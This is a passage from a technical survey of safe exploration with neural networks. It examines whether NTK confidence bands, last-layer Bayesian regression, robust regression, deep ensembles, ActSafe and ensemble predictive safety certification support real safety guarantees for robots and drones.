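The same features provide the uncertainty estimate. Let $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t}\psi(x_s)\psi(x_s)^\top$. Then $\hat\sigma_t(x) = \sqrt{\psi(x)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(x)}$ is, up to a factor of $\sqrt\lambda$, the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process with this kernel.

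### The norm bound returns

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, turn this approximation into a confidence band. They study contextual bandits, where the learner tries to earn a high reward and has no safety limit. Written for a constraint function $g$, their theorem says that for a sufficiently wide network, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

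$$|g(x) - N(x;W_t)| \le \frac{C_1 t}{\lambda m} + \beta_t\,\hat\sigma_t(x),$$

$$\beta_t = B + 2R\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} + C_2\,t\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{J/2}\sqrt{t/\lambda} + C_3\sqrt{t^3/(\lambda m)}.$$

The first two terms of $\beta_t$ cover smoothing and noise, as in the Gaussian process multiplier. The third covers the error from stopping training after $J$ steps of size $\eta$. The last term and the one outside $\beta_t$ cover the difference between a finite network and an infinitely wide one. With $B = 2$, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first two terms sum to about 5.5.

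$B$ is again a bound on an RKHS norm, this time the norm for the NTK, and an engineer has no better way to find it than before. The theorem therefore keeps the assumption that causes the most trouble for SafeOpt.

For ReLU networks, the norm bound also says less about neighbouring inputs. Near $\theta = 0$ the kernel falls by about $\theta/\pi$, so the general RKHS inequality gives

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le B\sqrt{2(2-k(x,x'))} \approx B\sqrt{2\theta/\pi}.$$

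With $B = 2$, a noise-free reading 0.3 m above the threshold certifies inputs less than two degrees away. Halving the margin cuts this angle to about a quarter, while under a Lipschitz bound it would only halve. No value of $B$ implies a Lipschitz constant for this kernel. Salgia and colleagues relate their regret bounds to those for the Matérn family of kernels, where ReLU corresponds to smoothness 1/2, one of the roughest choices in common use.

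This affects *NeuralBO* (Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta, 2023), which uses the same theory to optimize an unknown function over a continuous space. Its proof takes $g$ to be Lipschitz, with a constant computed from second derivatives of the NTK at coinciding inputs, but those derivatives are infinite for a ReLU network. Using a finer grid would probably repair the proof and increase the regret by a constant factor, but a safe learner still could not use the supposed Lipschitz constant to certify neighbouring inputs as safe.

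### Choosing inputs without using the noise

The theorem by Salgia and colleagues applies to one given input and data set, and it assumes that the tried inputs are independent of the noise. To cover 2,500 inputs and 100 rounds, we can divide $\delta$ among them, which raises the noise term only from 3.5 to 7.9. But independence is much harder to arrange, since a safe learner certifies a new setting because earlier readings were high, and those readings include noise.

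Phan-Trong and colleagues call the same assumption mild. But NeuralBO trains its network on all previous readings and uses it to choose the next input, so the noise in the first reading already affects the choice of the second input. The assumption removes the information gain from the multiplier, which is largely why their band is narrow.

If the learner chooses inputs adaptively, the noise term in the multiplier again depends on the information gain under the standard proof. For a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the best known bound on the information gain grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 3$ and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 100, ignoring constants, and the noise term rises from 3.5 to about 14.

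Large information gain also makes many regret bounds useless. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) introduced NeuralUCB, which always takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt T$ times the information gain. For a ReLU network with two or more inputs, this regret bound grows at least as fast as $T$. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) argues that it is linear in the worst case. In *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (2021), Kassraie and Krause proved the first sublinear bound that holds for general sequences of contexts. Their algorithm sorts the data into groups so that the choice of inputs within each group doesn't depend on the noise. A safe learner can't use this method unchanged, because the readings also determine which inputs it may add to a group.

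Convergence is still slow. For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, regret grows as $T^{(2d-1)/2d}$, so with ten inputs, halving the average regret takes about a million times as many rounds. Salgia and colleagues extended the result to the smoother activations $\max(0,z)^s$. With $s = 5$ and ten inputs, regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, and halving the average takes only 16 times as many rounds.

### How wide is wide enough?

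All these theorems require the width $m$ to exceed some polynomial in the number of rounds $T$. One condition in the proof by Phan-Trong and colleagues requires $m^{1/6}$ to exceed a multiple of $T^{19/6}$, so $m$ has to grow at least as fast as $T^{19}$. For 100 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, each layer would need $10^{38}$ units. Their experiments used 500 units and ran for 2,000 rounds.

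Salgia and colleagues don't state their polynomial. The last term of $\beta_t$ alone is small only if $m$ is much larger than $t^3$, which is 8 billion after 2,000 rounds. They ran experiments for 2,000 rounds with 20 to 80 hidden units and set the norm bound by hand to 4 or 1. Their algorithm had lower regret than the other neural methods on both artificial and real data, and smoother activations reduced it further, but the theorem doesn't explain these results.

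The required width also depends on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the kernel matrix, which measures how distinguishable the inputs are. SafeOpt relies on repeated trials, but repeating an input makes $\lambda_0$ zero, and the theorems then don't apply. The engineer could avoid this by averaging repeated readings and entering them as one. But inputs that are merely close together still require a wider network, because the width has to grow with a power of $1/\lambda_0$, and $\lambda_0$ is only about 0.003 for two inputs at an angle of 0.01.

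A simpler way to satisfy the width condition is to use the infinitely wide network itself, whose predictions have a closed form and require no training. The result is a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel, and once the kernel is rescaled, Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem covers adaptively chosen inputs. An engineer who wants a certificate therefore gains nothing from the finite network, which only adds errors to the same prediction.

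The finite network can also require large matrices. Phan-Trong and colleagues say that NeuralBO scales linearly with the number of data points, but $V_t$ has one row for every weight. A network with ten inputs, two layers of weights and a width of 500 has 5,500 weights, which gives a manageable matrix. Adding another hidden layer of the same width raises the number of weights to 255,500, and the matrix would take up over 500 gigabytes. The engineer can compute the same uncertainty from a $t\times t$ matrix instead, but then computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, as it does for Gaussian processes.

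### Do realistic networks behave this way?

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested the theory on networks of ordinary and extreme width. In one test, they examined a condition for fast training with natural gradient descent, an optimizer that takes curvature into account. The condition requires that the features $\psi(x)$ hardly change as the weights move, and it holds for an infinitely wide network. They used a two-layer ReLU network and just 16 data points, a case where the theory guarantees fast training at sufficient width. The condition failed at every width they tried, up to 10 million units. The change in the features shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the width, so halving it takes 64 times as many units.

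Deeper networks were further from linear. For a ten-layer image classifier trained on 400 pictures, the measure of nonlinearity was many orders of magnitude above the limit, and adding data increased it. In a separate experiment, the weights of such classifiers still changed a lot when training continued to high accuracy, even in networks wider than those commonly used. Failing a sufficient condition for fast training doesn't prove that the confidence band is false, but the derivation of the band assumes that the features stay fixed, and the features of these networks changed during training.

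Wenger and colleagues tested neural bandits directly by running NeuralUCB on standard classification data sets with the multiplier that the theory prescribes. Even for a three-layer network, the multiplier soon became so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time and ignored its predictions. Only random choice had worse regret, and NeuralUCB often did no better than random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. NeuralUCB's creators had used a constant multiplier in their own experiments, much as the implementers of SafeOpt did.

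The best constant multiplier in these tests was 0.01. That suits an algorithm judged by regret, since a wrong guess loses a little reward. As a safety margin, it would make the band so narrow that the learner would in effect trust the network's prediction. The theoretical multiplier would make the band too wide to certify anything as safe. Wenger and colleagues also had some success fitting the multiplier to the data by marginal likelihood, a measure of how well a probabilistic model explains its observations. The fitted multiplier came close to the best constant without a search, but neither has a proof of coverage.

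They limited their conclusions to architectures in current use whose initial weights are scaled as NTK theory prescribes, and left open whether wider networks or other scalings would behave better.

### Regret theorems without safety theorems

None of the neural bandit theorems above limits how often the learner breaks an unknown constraint. There seems to be no well-known theorem for trained networks that, like SafeOpt's, guarantees safety in every round and convergence to the best reachable input, or even one with the weaker guarantee that total violation grows more slowly than $T$.

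*Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses the NTK for safety, but to predict how training will change a policy and to make the policy follow prescribed action probabilities in selected states. The engineer has to know in advance which behaviour is safe in those states, so the method only enforces a known constraint.

The missing theorem for finite networks isn't obviously impossible. A version already exists for the infinite-width kernel, because SafeOpt works with any kernel for which the norm bound holds. For a finite network, the proof would need a confidence band that stays valid when points are chosen adaptively, with numerical values for constants such as $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. Ding and colleagues' bound on the worst error doesn't rely on the NTK, but it doesn't meet these requirements either.

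### Learning only the last layer

If only the last layer changes during the trials, the learner doesn't need a wide network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the $d$ outputs of the frozen layers. The prediction is then $w^\top\phi(x)$, which is linear in the unknown weights $w$, so the confidence ellipsoids for linear constraints apply with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. If two features are enough to describe a drone's clearance, two noise-free readings at sufficiently different gains determine the clearance at every gain, however curved the function is.

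In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) study robots with partly unknown dynamics, such as a free-flying spacecraft that carries a payload of unknown mass. Before deployment, they train a network on trajectories from many systems with different payloads. This meta-training produces the features and a normal prior for the last layer, with mean $\bar w_0$ and covariance $\sigma^2\Lambda_0^{-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale. On the new robot, Bayesian linear regression updates only the last layer.

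Their guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- The robot starts in a region where a known controller keeps it safe under every possible payload. This region serves as the safe seed.
- For every possible payload, some choice of last-layer weights $w^*$ reproduces the unknown part of the dynamics exactly, at all states and controls.
- With high probability over the payloads, $w^*$ lies inside an ellipsoid that the prior predicts.

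The random disturbances must also be bounded. Lew and colleagues then prove that, for each component of the dynamics, the following holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least $1-2\delta'$:

$$(w^*-\bar w_t)^\top\Lambda_t\,(w^*-\bar w_t) \le \beta_t^2,$$

$$\beta_t = \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det\Lambda_t/\det\Lambda_0}}{\delta'}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\,\chi^2_d(1-\delta')}\right).$$

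Here $\bar w_t$ is the current estimate, $\Lambda_t$ is $\Lambda_0$ plus the information from the new data, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The number $\chi^2_d(1-\delta')$ sets the size of the prior ellipsoid. With $n$ components and $\delta' = \delta/2n$, the total failure probability is $\delta$.

With ten features, $\delta' = 0.05$ and an evenly scaled prior, $\beta_0$ is about 6.7 times $\sigma$. If the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_0$ is 100 times the smallest, the formula gives about 45 times $\sigma$. Lew and colleagues noticed that this eigenvalue ratio dominates early on, when the bounds are most conservative, and they added a penalty to the meta-training to keep it small. But the proof still holds if the ratio is capped at 1, because new data can only increase $\Lambda_t$, so the prior's contribution to the error never exceeds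 its initial size. The cap reduces the 45 to 6.7.

The robot then plans only movements that satisfy every constraint for all last-layer weights in the ellipsoid and all possible disturbances. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies all constraints for the whole operation, even if the operation's length is not known in advance. The guarantee holds even if an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal. It is therefore much closer to SafeOpt's safety guarantee than anything in the neural bandit papers, although it does not include a rate of convergence to a best input. Lew and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and on spacecraft hardware, and report that their multipliers were small enough to use in practice instead of rule-of-thumb values.

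### When the features miss something

Lew and colleagues point out that their assumptions amount to a norm bound in the RKHS generated by the learned features. Their method gets both the kernel and the size of the norm from experience with similar systems, whereas SafeOpt's user has to guess them.

The features are assumed to satisfy a strict form of realizability, in which some setting of the last layer reproduces the true dynamics. Suppose all the training payloads were bolted to the robot, and the new one swings on a cable. It may be that no setting of the last layer reproduces the swinging motion. If none does, the ellipsoid will still shrink as data arrive, but around the wrong dynamics, as in the four-action example where the true function was missing from the class.

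A small error in the features can also allow a much larger error in the result. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pure Exploration in Kernel and Neural Bandits*, study how to find a nearly best option when $d$ features describe every reward to within a known error. Their guarantee allows the chosen option to fall short of the best by up to that error times a factor of order $\sqrt d$. With ten features, the factor is about 69. They cite a hard example in which improving on the $\sqrt d$ dependence takes exponentially many samples, even without noise. If clearance behaved the same way, features accurate to a millimetre could support a certificate accurate only to about 7 cm.

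The error level must be known. Zhu and colleagues also give an algorithm for an unknown error level, which starts to return good options after a certain number of samples but can't detect when it has begun to do so. This would be a much worse problem in safe exploration, where a certificate must be known to be correct before the learner acts. Lew and colleagues mention that their analysis could allow for an approximation error with larger confidence sets, but they don't carry this out.

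A learner could instead keep improving its features during the trials. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) does this but bases its exploration on the last layer only. It claims the first proof that such schemes converge. The proof again uses NTK theory and concerns regret. Retraining causes an additional problem for a safety certificate, because an ellipsoid for the old last layer does not bound the weights attached to new features.

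### Robust regression when the trials differ from the training data

Safe exploration involves covariate shift, in which new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. Robust regression accounts for this shift by choosing predictions that do well even under the worst-case relationship consistent with the training data.

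Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, train a deep model of this type to predict uncertainty bounds directly. They derive bounds on its error under the new distribution and connect them to safety and stability bounds for a controller. The method is intended for tasks such as an agile manoeuvre close to a boundary, which the system works up to by collecting data safely. In their experiments, it could outperform safe exploration with a Gaussian process when a good prior was hard to specify.

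The basic calculation behind error bounds under covariate shift uses the density ratio, which compares how often an input occurs in the planned trials and in the training data. If this ratio is at most $W$ everywhere, then

$$\text{mean squared error in the trials} \;\le\; W\cdot\text{mean squared error on the training distribution}.$$

Suppose the training gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network's root-mean-square error on new samples from that range is 0.01 m. The engineer plans trials spread evenly over a window of width 0.05 inside the range. The ratio is 20, so the root-mean-square error in the window is at most about 0.045 m. The probability of an error above 0.3 m is then at most 2.2% per trial. Over 100 trials these limits add up to more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for the whole run.

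A limit on how fast the error can change improves this a great deal. If the difference between the network and the true clearance changes by at most 2 m per unit of gain, a large error at one setting implies fairly large errors nearby, which would raise the average. In this example, the worst error in the window is then at most

$$(3\cdot 2\cdot 0.05\cdot 0.002)^{1/3} \approx 0.08\ \text{m}.$$

The engineer can control part of that limit by restricting how strongly each layer of the network amplifies its input. The rest depends on the true clearance, so the engineer again needs a Lipschitz constant for $g$. Regularity also matters for the training error, because a theoretical bound on the error at fresh samples requires limiting the network's complexity.

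The density ratio causes more trouble at the edge of the data. If the next trials cover gains from 0.05 to 1.05, the 5% of them above 1 have a training density of zero and an infinite ratio, so the inequality gives no useful bound. To keep the ratio finite, the training data must already include some trials at every new setting, and those trials must have been safe. Moving the distribution gradually doesn't avoid this, because density ratios alone never certify a setting that could not have appeared before. Expanding to such settings requires a prior assumption, such as smoothness or a reliable description of how the system behaves outside the data.

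### What an engineer would have to verify

| Method | What must be true | How an engineer could check it | What the theory then gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide network | The constraint has a known NTK norm bound, the width is sufficient, and the inputs don't depend on the noise | Width is checkable once the constants are known; the norm bound has no direct test | An error bound at a given input, and bounds on regret |
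| Learned features with an adjustable last layer | The features can express the new system, and the prior is wide enough | Test the model on similar systems left out of the training | Safety for the whole operation with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
| Robust regression | The density ratio is bounded and the network is regular enough | Compare the planned inputs with the training inputs | Bounds on the error under the trial distribution, which Liu and colleagues connect to safety |

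An engineer with only one drone and no records of similar ones has little reason to choose any of these methods for the certificate. A Lipschitz bound on clearance is easier to judge than an NTK norm and doesn't depend on the width of a network.

A manufacturer with many earlier drones or a good simulator, by contrast, can collect data to check the last-layer assumptions before the first risky flight, though it may need a lot of it. For a robot with six state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the prior ellipsoid for each component may fail on at most about 0.4% of systems. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the manufacturer would have to test about 720 systems drawn from the same population and find no failures. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, but the result applies to the real drone only if the simulated population covers it.

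## Do ensembles provide guarantees or only assume them?

Engineers who want an uncertainty estimate from a neural network more often train a deep ensemble than use a very wide network or freeze its early layers. A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design, fitted to the same data from different random starting points. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty estimate. Fitting the same data makes the networks agree near the measurements, but they can differ elsewhere. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network also predicts the scale of the noise, which helps engineers tell noise from a lack of data.

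However, the networks can agree and all be wrong. Suppose that $h = 0$ and five networks predict constraint values of 0.42, 0.45, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.41 at an untried input. The mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation about 0.014, so the mean minus two standard deviations is about 0.40. If the true value is −0.1, the trial is unsafe, and the band would have needed a multiplier of at least 37.5 instead of 2 to contain that value. Such an error is plausible because the networks share their design and their data, so they may all continue the same trend past the last measurement.

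Even under ideal conditions, a multiplier of 2 is too small for five networks. If the true value were a sixth draw from the same normal distribution as the five predictions, it would still fall below the lower limit 8.9% of the time, partly because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Reducing this to the failure probability of 0.0005 per trial in the earlier 100-trial example would require a multiplier of about 10.5.

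### Calibration as a premise

Many safety proofs for learned models begin by assuming that such errors don't occur. They concern systems that move from state to state according to unknown dynamics $F$, so that the next state is $F(s,a)$ plus noise when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The model supplies a prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ after $n$ rounds of data. It is well-calibrated if there are multipliers $\beta_n$ such that

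$$\Pr\big(|F(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s, a \text{ and } n \ge 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the inequality applies to each state variable separately. This is a valid confidence band, with the dynamics in place of the constraint function. A proof that starts from a well-calibrated model therefore takes as its premise what Chowdhury and Gopalan had to prove for Gaussian processes.

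*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) makes this assumption to keep a controlled system stable. The method uses an energy-like function $v$ and certifies a region if $v$ is sure to fall at every step from every state in it. If $v$ is now 1.0, the model predicts 0.80 for the next step, and $v$ changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then a spread of 0.014 and a multiplier of 2 give an upper limit of $0.80 + 2\cdot2\cdot0.014 \approx 0.86$. This is below 1.0, so the step passes the test. A multiplier of 37.5 would raise the limit to 1.85, and the step would fail.

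"Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees" states that any well-calibrated model is sufficient for safety, but it uses Gaussian processes to analyse exploration. In its experiment, a simulated pendulum never fell during learning. The controller was a neural network, but safety depended on the dynamics model, which was a Gaussian process.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) then used the same premise for efficient learning without a safety limit in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, plans as if it could choose the most favourable dynamics inside the band. It adds imaginary controls $\eta$ between −1 and 1 and predicts the next state as $\mu + \beta\sigma\eta$. The regret bound holds for every calibrated model, but Curi and colleagues prove only for Gaussian processes that regret grows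 more slowly than the number of episodes. In their experiments H-UCRL also worked with ensembles, and it swung up a pendulum even when a penalty on large actions kept other methods from swinging it up.

An optimistic learner loses only some reward when its confidence band doesn't contain the true function, so the success of ensembles in optimistic exploration is weak evidence that they can support a safety certificate.

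The definition requires only that suitable multipliers exist, which is often easy to satisfy. If the spread is never below 0.01 and the prediction error never exceeds 1, a multiplier of 100 always works. But an engineer who doesn't know the largest error can't find that number. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires the user to supply the sequence of multipliers as an input to its algorithm. Sometimes no suitable multiplier exists, because the spread of two networks is zero where their predictions cross, and no finite multiplier covers an error there.

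### What ActSafe proves

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) used the premise for safe exploration with large networks. Each input is now a policy $\pi$, which the learner runs for an episode of $T$ steps. The episode incurs costs, such as 1 for every collision, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget. In the earlier notation, $g(\pi)$ is minus the expected total cost and $h$ is minus the budget.

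ActSafe keeps the set $\mathcal M_n$ of all dynamics that lie inside every band so far. For each policy, it computes the highest expected cost under any dynamics in $\mathcal M_n$. If the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal M_n$, the true expected cost can't exceed this worst case, so a policy whose worst case is within the budget is safe. ActSafe also certifies nearby policies, using Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost. It starts from a safe seed of policies. For the first $n^*$ episodes, it runs the certified policy whose trajectory has the greatest model uncertainty, regardless of reward. After that, it maximizes reward within the certified set.

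The theorem assumes that each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs is safe. After $n^*$ episodes it can also return a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that $H$ expansions of the seed could reach, where $n^*$ is the smallest number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{C\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

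Here $\gamma_n$ is the information gain, and $C$ combines the noise level, the number of state variables and the largest possible reward and cost. As and colleagues believe this is the first result to combine safety with a finite number of episodes for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. The number of episodes is very large, however, because it grows as $T^6$, which is $10^{18}$ for episodes of 1,000 steps. If the engineer tolerates an error proportional to the episode's length, the requirement still grows as $T^4$, or $10^{12}$.

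Safety here means keeping the expected cost within the budget, so a single episode can exceed the budget without contradicting the theorem. The exception is a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is zero, an episode's cost is zero with probability one.

As and colleagues prove the premise in this setting only for Gaussian processes. They add that their results extend to other well-calibrated models. The safety guarantee extends immediately, since its proof uses only the band. The convergence guarantee would need a replacement for $\gamma_n$, because an ensemble has no information gain that is known to grow slowly.

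### ActSafe with an ensemble

For tasks where the learner sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models, which are networks that predict how a compressed description of the scene will change. They define the set of plausible dynamics as only the members of the ensemble. Taken literally, the premise requires one of a handful of trained networks to be exactly right.

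In practice they don't search this set for the worst case. They add a penalty to the cost at each step, equal to the disagreement between the networks times a weight $\lambda$, and they set $\lambda$ by hand. One of their lemmas suggests how large it would have to be for a proof. The lemma limits the error in the predicted cost to

$$\frac{T\,C_{\max}\,(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

times the total model uncertainty along the trajectory, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the noise scale. With $T = 1{,}000$, $C_{\max} = 1$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight is 60,000. The budget in their main benchmark, Safety-Gym, was 25 per episode. A total uncertainty of 0.0004 over the whole episode would use it up, and the learner could hardly certify anything.

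The ensemble also needed data before it could protect the learner. Because As and colleagues regard safety with randomly initialized networks as impractical without prior knowledge, they allowed 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations didn't count. That is 4% of the five million steps in a run, but it amounts to 200 full episodes. These data correspond to a safe seed only if someone can collect them under supervision.

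| Experiment in *ActSafe* | Model of the dynamics | Violations after any warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | No cost in ten episodes of exploration |
| Safety-Gym from images | Ensemble | Far fewer than the competing methods |
| Safety-Gym with sparse rewards | Ensemble | One, in the task of reaching a goal |
| Transfer to a robot with different motors and floor damping | Ensemble, trained first for 300,000 simulated steps | Not always safe without the penalty and the log barrier |

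These 2024 results were good for learners with 750,000 policy parameters, far more than SafeOpt can handle. In Safety-Gym, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but incurred a much lower safety cost. The counts don't show whether each episode was safe, however, because the researchers estimated the expected cost after each stage of training by averaging 50 episodes.

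Low counts don't show that the ensemble was calibrated either, because As and colleagues report costs and rewards, not how often the true next state lay within the range of the networks' predictions. The planner, which uses the log-barrier method of Usmanova and colleagues, was partly responsible for the low counts. When As and colleagues replaced that method with a different constrained optimizer but kept the warm-up data, the learner no longer satisfied the constraint throughout training. The Gaussian process experiments also only approximated the worst case, by sampling a number of trajectories and using the one with the highest cost, although a worse trajectory could exist.

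### Planning with five networks at once

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) combines an ensemble with predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. A learning algorithm proposes an action. For each of five networks, the method predicts a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the future states. It then looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that makes all five tubes satisfy the constraints and end in a region from which a backup controller can keep the system safe. If it finds no such plan, it continues with the previous one.

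The true trajectory doesn't have to follow any one of the five tubes to stay within the permitted states. Those states form a convex set, so if all the tubes lie inside it, every state between them does too. In the numerical example at the start, this would cover a true value of 0.435 but not −0.1, which lies outside the range of the five predictions.

Gronauer and colleagues assume that the ensemble is accurate enough to capture the true trajectories, which they call a very strong assumption because a network is reliable only where it has data. They give an informal argument for safety under this and three other assumptions. Their implementation departs from these assumptions in two ways. The tubes come from a linear approximation, so they could miss the true state even if the networks' one-step predictions were perfect. The final region is the convex hull of earlier states for which the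 program found a plan, but finding those plans doesn't prove that the backup controller works everywhere inside the hull.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole, two-joint arm and drone. A simple stabilizing controller first collected 8,000 samples, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 samples per second. The method then broke the constraints much less often than the competing algorithms. In tests on the pendulum, ensembles of five networks led to fewer violations than smaller ensembles. But violations reached zero only on the pendulum and nearly zero only on the drone. Both results came only after the researchers added a rough physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20%.

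A simple example suggests why a rough model helps so much. Suppose one term of the dynamics is $10x$, the data cover $x$ up to 0.5, and the network fits them perfectly but stays flat beyond that point. At $x = 1$ it predicts 5 instead of 10. If a physical model supplies $8x$ and the network learns only the remaining $2x$, the combined prediction is $8 + 1 = 9$, and the error falls from 5 to 1. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't have reduced the original error, because all of them could flatten out at the same place.

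Depending on the settings, the solver failed to find a plan in up to 2% of steps, and in about 39% in the worst case on the two-joint arm. After enough failures in a row, the program replaced the hard constraints with penalties, which do not rule out violations.

### Adding a random function

One change to the training procedure does give the spread of an ensemble a precise meaning, at least for infinitely wide networks. Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, use it for optimization without a safety limit. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one function at random from those that are plausible given the data, then tries the input where that function is highest. Dai and colleagues draw the function by training a network from a random start, as for one member of an ensemble, but they train the sum

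$$N(x;W) + \psi(x)^\top v$$

instead of the network alone. As before, $\psi(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight at the start of training. The vector $v$ contains fresh random numbers, with zeros for the last layer, and stays fixed. Training also penalizes the distance between the weights and their starting values.

The added term corrects the networks' spread before they see any data. A trained network is a draw from the Gaussian process posterior with the neural tangent kernel only if the untrained function is a draw from the prior with the same kernel. An untrained network has too little variance, because its random output includes only the last layer's share of the kernel. In the two-layer ReLU network described earlier, each layer contributes 1 to the kernel at identical inputs, for a total of 2. The network's initial output therefore has a variance of 1, and the added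 term supplies the other 1. With eight hidden layers and the usual scaling, the last layer's share is only one-ninth, so a plain ensemble starts with a third of the correct standard deviation.

Dai and colleagues used a network of that depth to fit a smooth function of one variable. Between 0.2 and 0.4, where there were no data, the plain ensemble's predictions varied less than those of their method. When they used the ensemble to choose inputs, it failed to find the optimum. This small experiment shows a kind of overconfidence that would make a safety certificate unreliable.

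Their theorem assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, as in the Bayesian reading of SafeOpt. Under this assumption, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ for infinitely wide networks. For finite width, they prove a bound only for a variant that trains a linear model on the features $\psi(x)$. This bound requires a width of order $T^{24}$, or $10^{48}$ units for 100 rounds if constants are ignored. By their formula, a width that grows faster than $T^{16}$ would be enough for the average regret to keep shrinking, but $T^{16}$ is still $10^{32}$ units for 100 rounds. Their experiments used at most a few hundred units per layer. They also set the multiplier to 1, while the formula in the theorem gives about 42 in round 100 with 2,500 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$ (or 6.5 if the formula should contain the usual square root).

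Exact posterior draws could in principle also support a safety certificate. Under the Bayesian assumption, the true function and $M$ independently trained networks are all draws from the same posterior. The learner picks a candidate input, trains $M$ new networks, and tries the input only if all of them predict a value of at least $h$. A certified input can be unsafe only if the true value is the lowest of all $M+1$, which happens with probability at most $1/(M+1)$. Limiting the failure probability to 0.0005 therefore requires training 1,999 new networks per candidate. The draws are exact only at infinite width, where the closed-form Gaussian process gives the same protection without training any networks.

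### Can recalibration restore the band?

Curi and colleagues concede that neural networks aren't calibrated in general, but write that recalibrating them can satisfy the assumption. As and colleagues also suggest recalibrating neural networks. So does *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), whose safety theorem also assumes a well-calibrated model. All three papers refer to a 2018 recalibration method by Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon.

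In the simplest form of recalibration, the engineer sets some readings aside, divides each prediction error by the ensemble's spread at that input, and picks a multiplier large enough to cover 95% of these ratios. The resulting intervals will contain about 95% of new readings from the same source. Statisticians call such intervals calibrated, but in the safety theorems the word has a much stronger meaning, that the band covers every state and action in every round at once.

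More data can narrow part of this gap. If the engineer uses the largest of $n$ ratios as the multiplier, a new reading from the same source falls outside the interval with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. Conformal prediction builds on this kind of argument. A run of 100 trials with a total risk of 5% would then need 1,999 readings held out from training. That is realistic for a robot that records its state many times a second, but not for an engineer who gets one number per flight.

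The other part of the gap comes from where the readings are taken. All the readings set aside come from inputs that were already certified, while the next trial may lie at the edge of the certified set. Suppose the five networks in the first example had errors of at most 0.02 and a spread of 0.01 at gains up to 0.5. Recalibration would give a multiplier of about 2. If the next gain is 0.6 and the true value there is −0.1, the multiplier needs to be 37.5, and this can't be detected from readings at gains below 0.5.

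No recalibration method can solve this without a further assumption. Two constraint functions can give the same readings at every certified input while only one of them is safe at the next input, as with $g_1$ and $g_3$ in the four-action example. Recalibrating after every round doesn't help, because the reading that would widen the band comes from the unsafe trial.

A limit on how fast the ensemble's error can change would be enough. In the example, suppose the engineer assumes that the error changes by at most 2 per unit of gain. At a gain of 0.6, the error would then be at most $0.02 + 2\cdot0.1 = 0.22$ and the lower limit would be $0.43 - 0.22 = 0.21$, so the learner would certify the input. But the error actually grows from at most 0.02 to 0.53 over that distance, a change of at least 5.1 per unit. With a correct limit of 6, the lower limit falls to −0.19 and the learner does not certify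 the input. This is a Lipschitz certificate with the ensemble as its starting point. It allows longer steps than LoSBO's only if the ensemble's error varies more slowly than $g$ itself, and the engineer has to justify that from knowledge of the system.

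## Can conformal prediction give safety without assumptions about the function?

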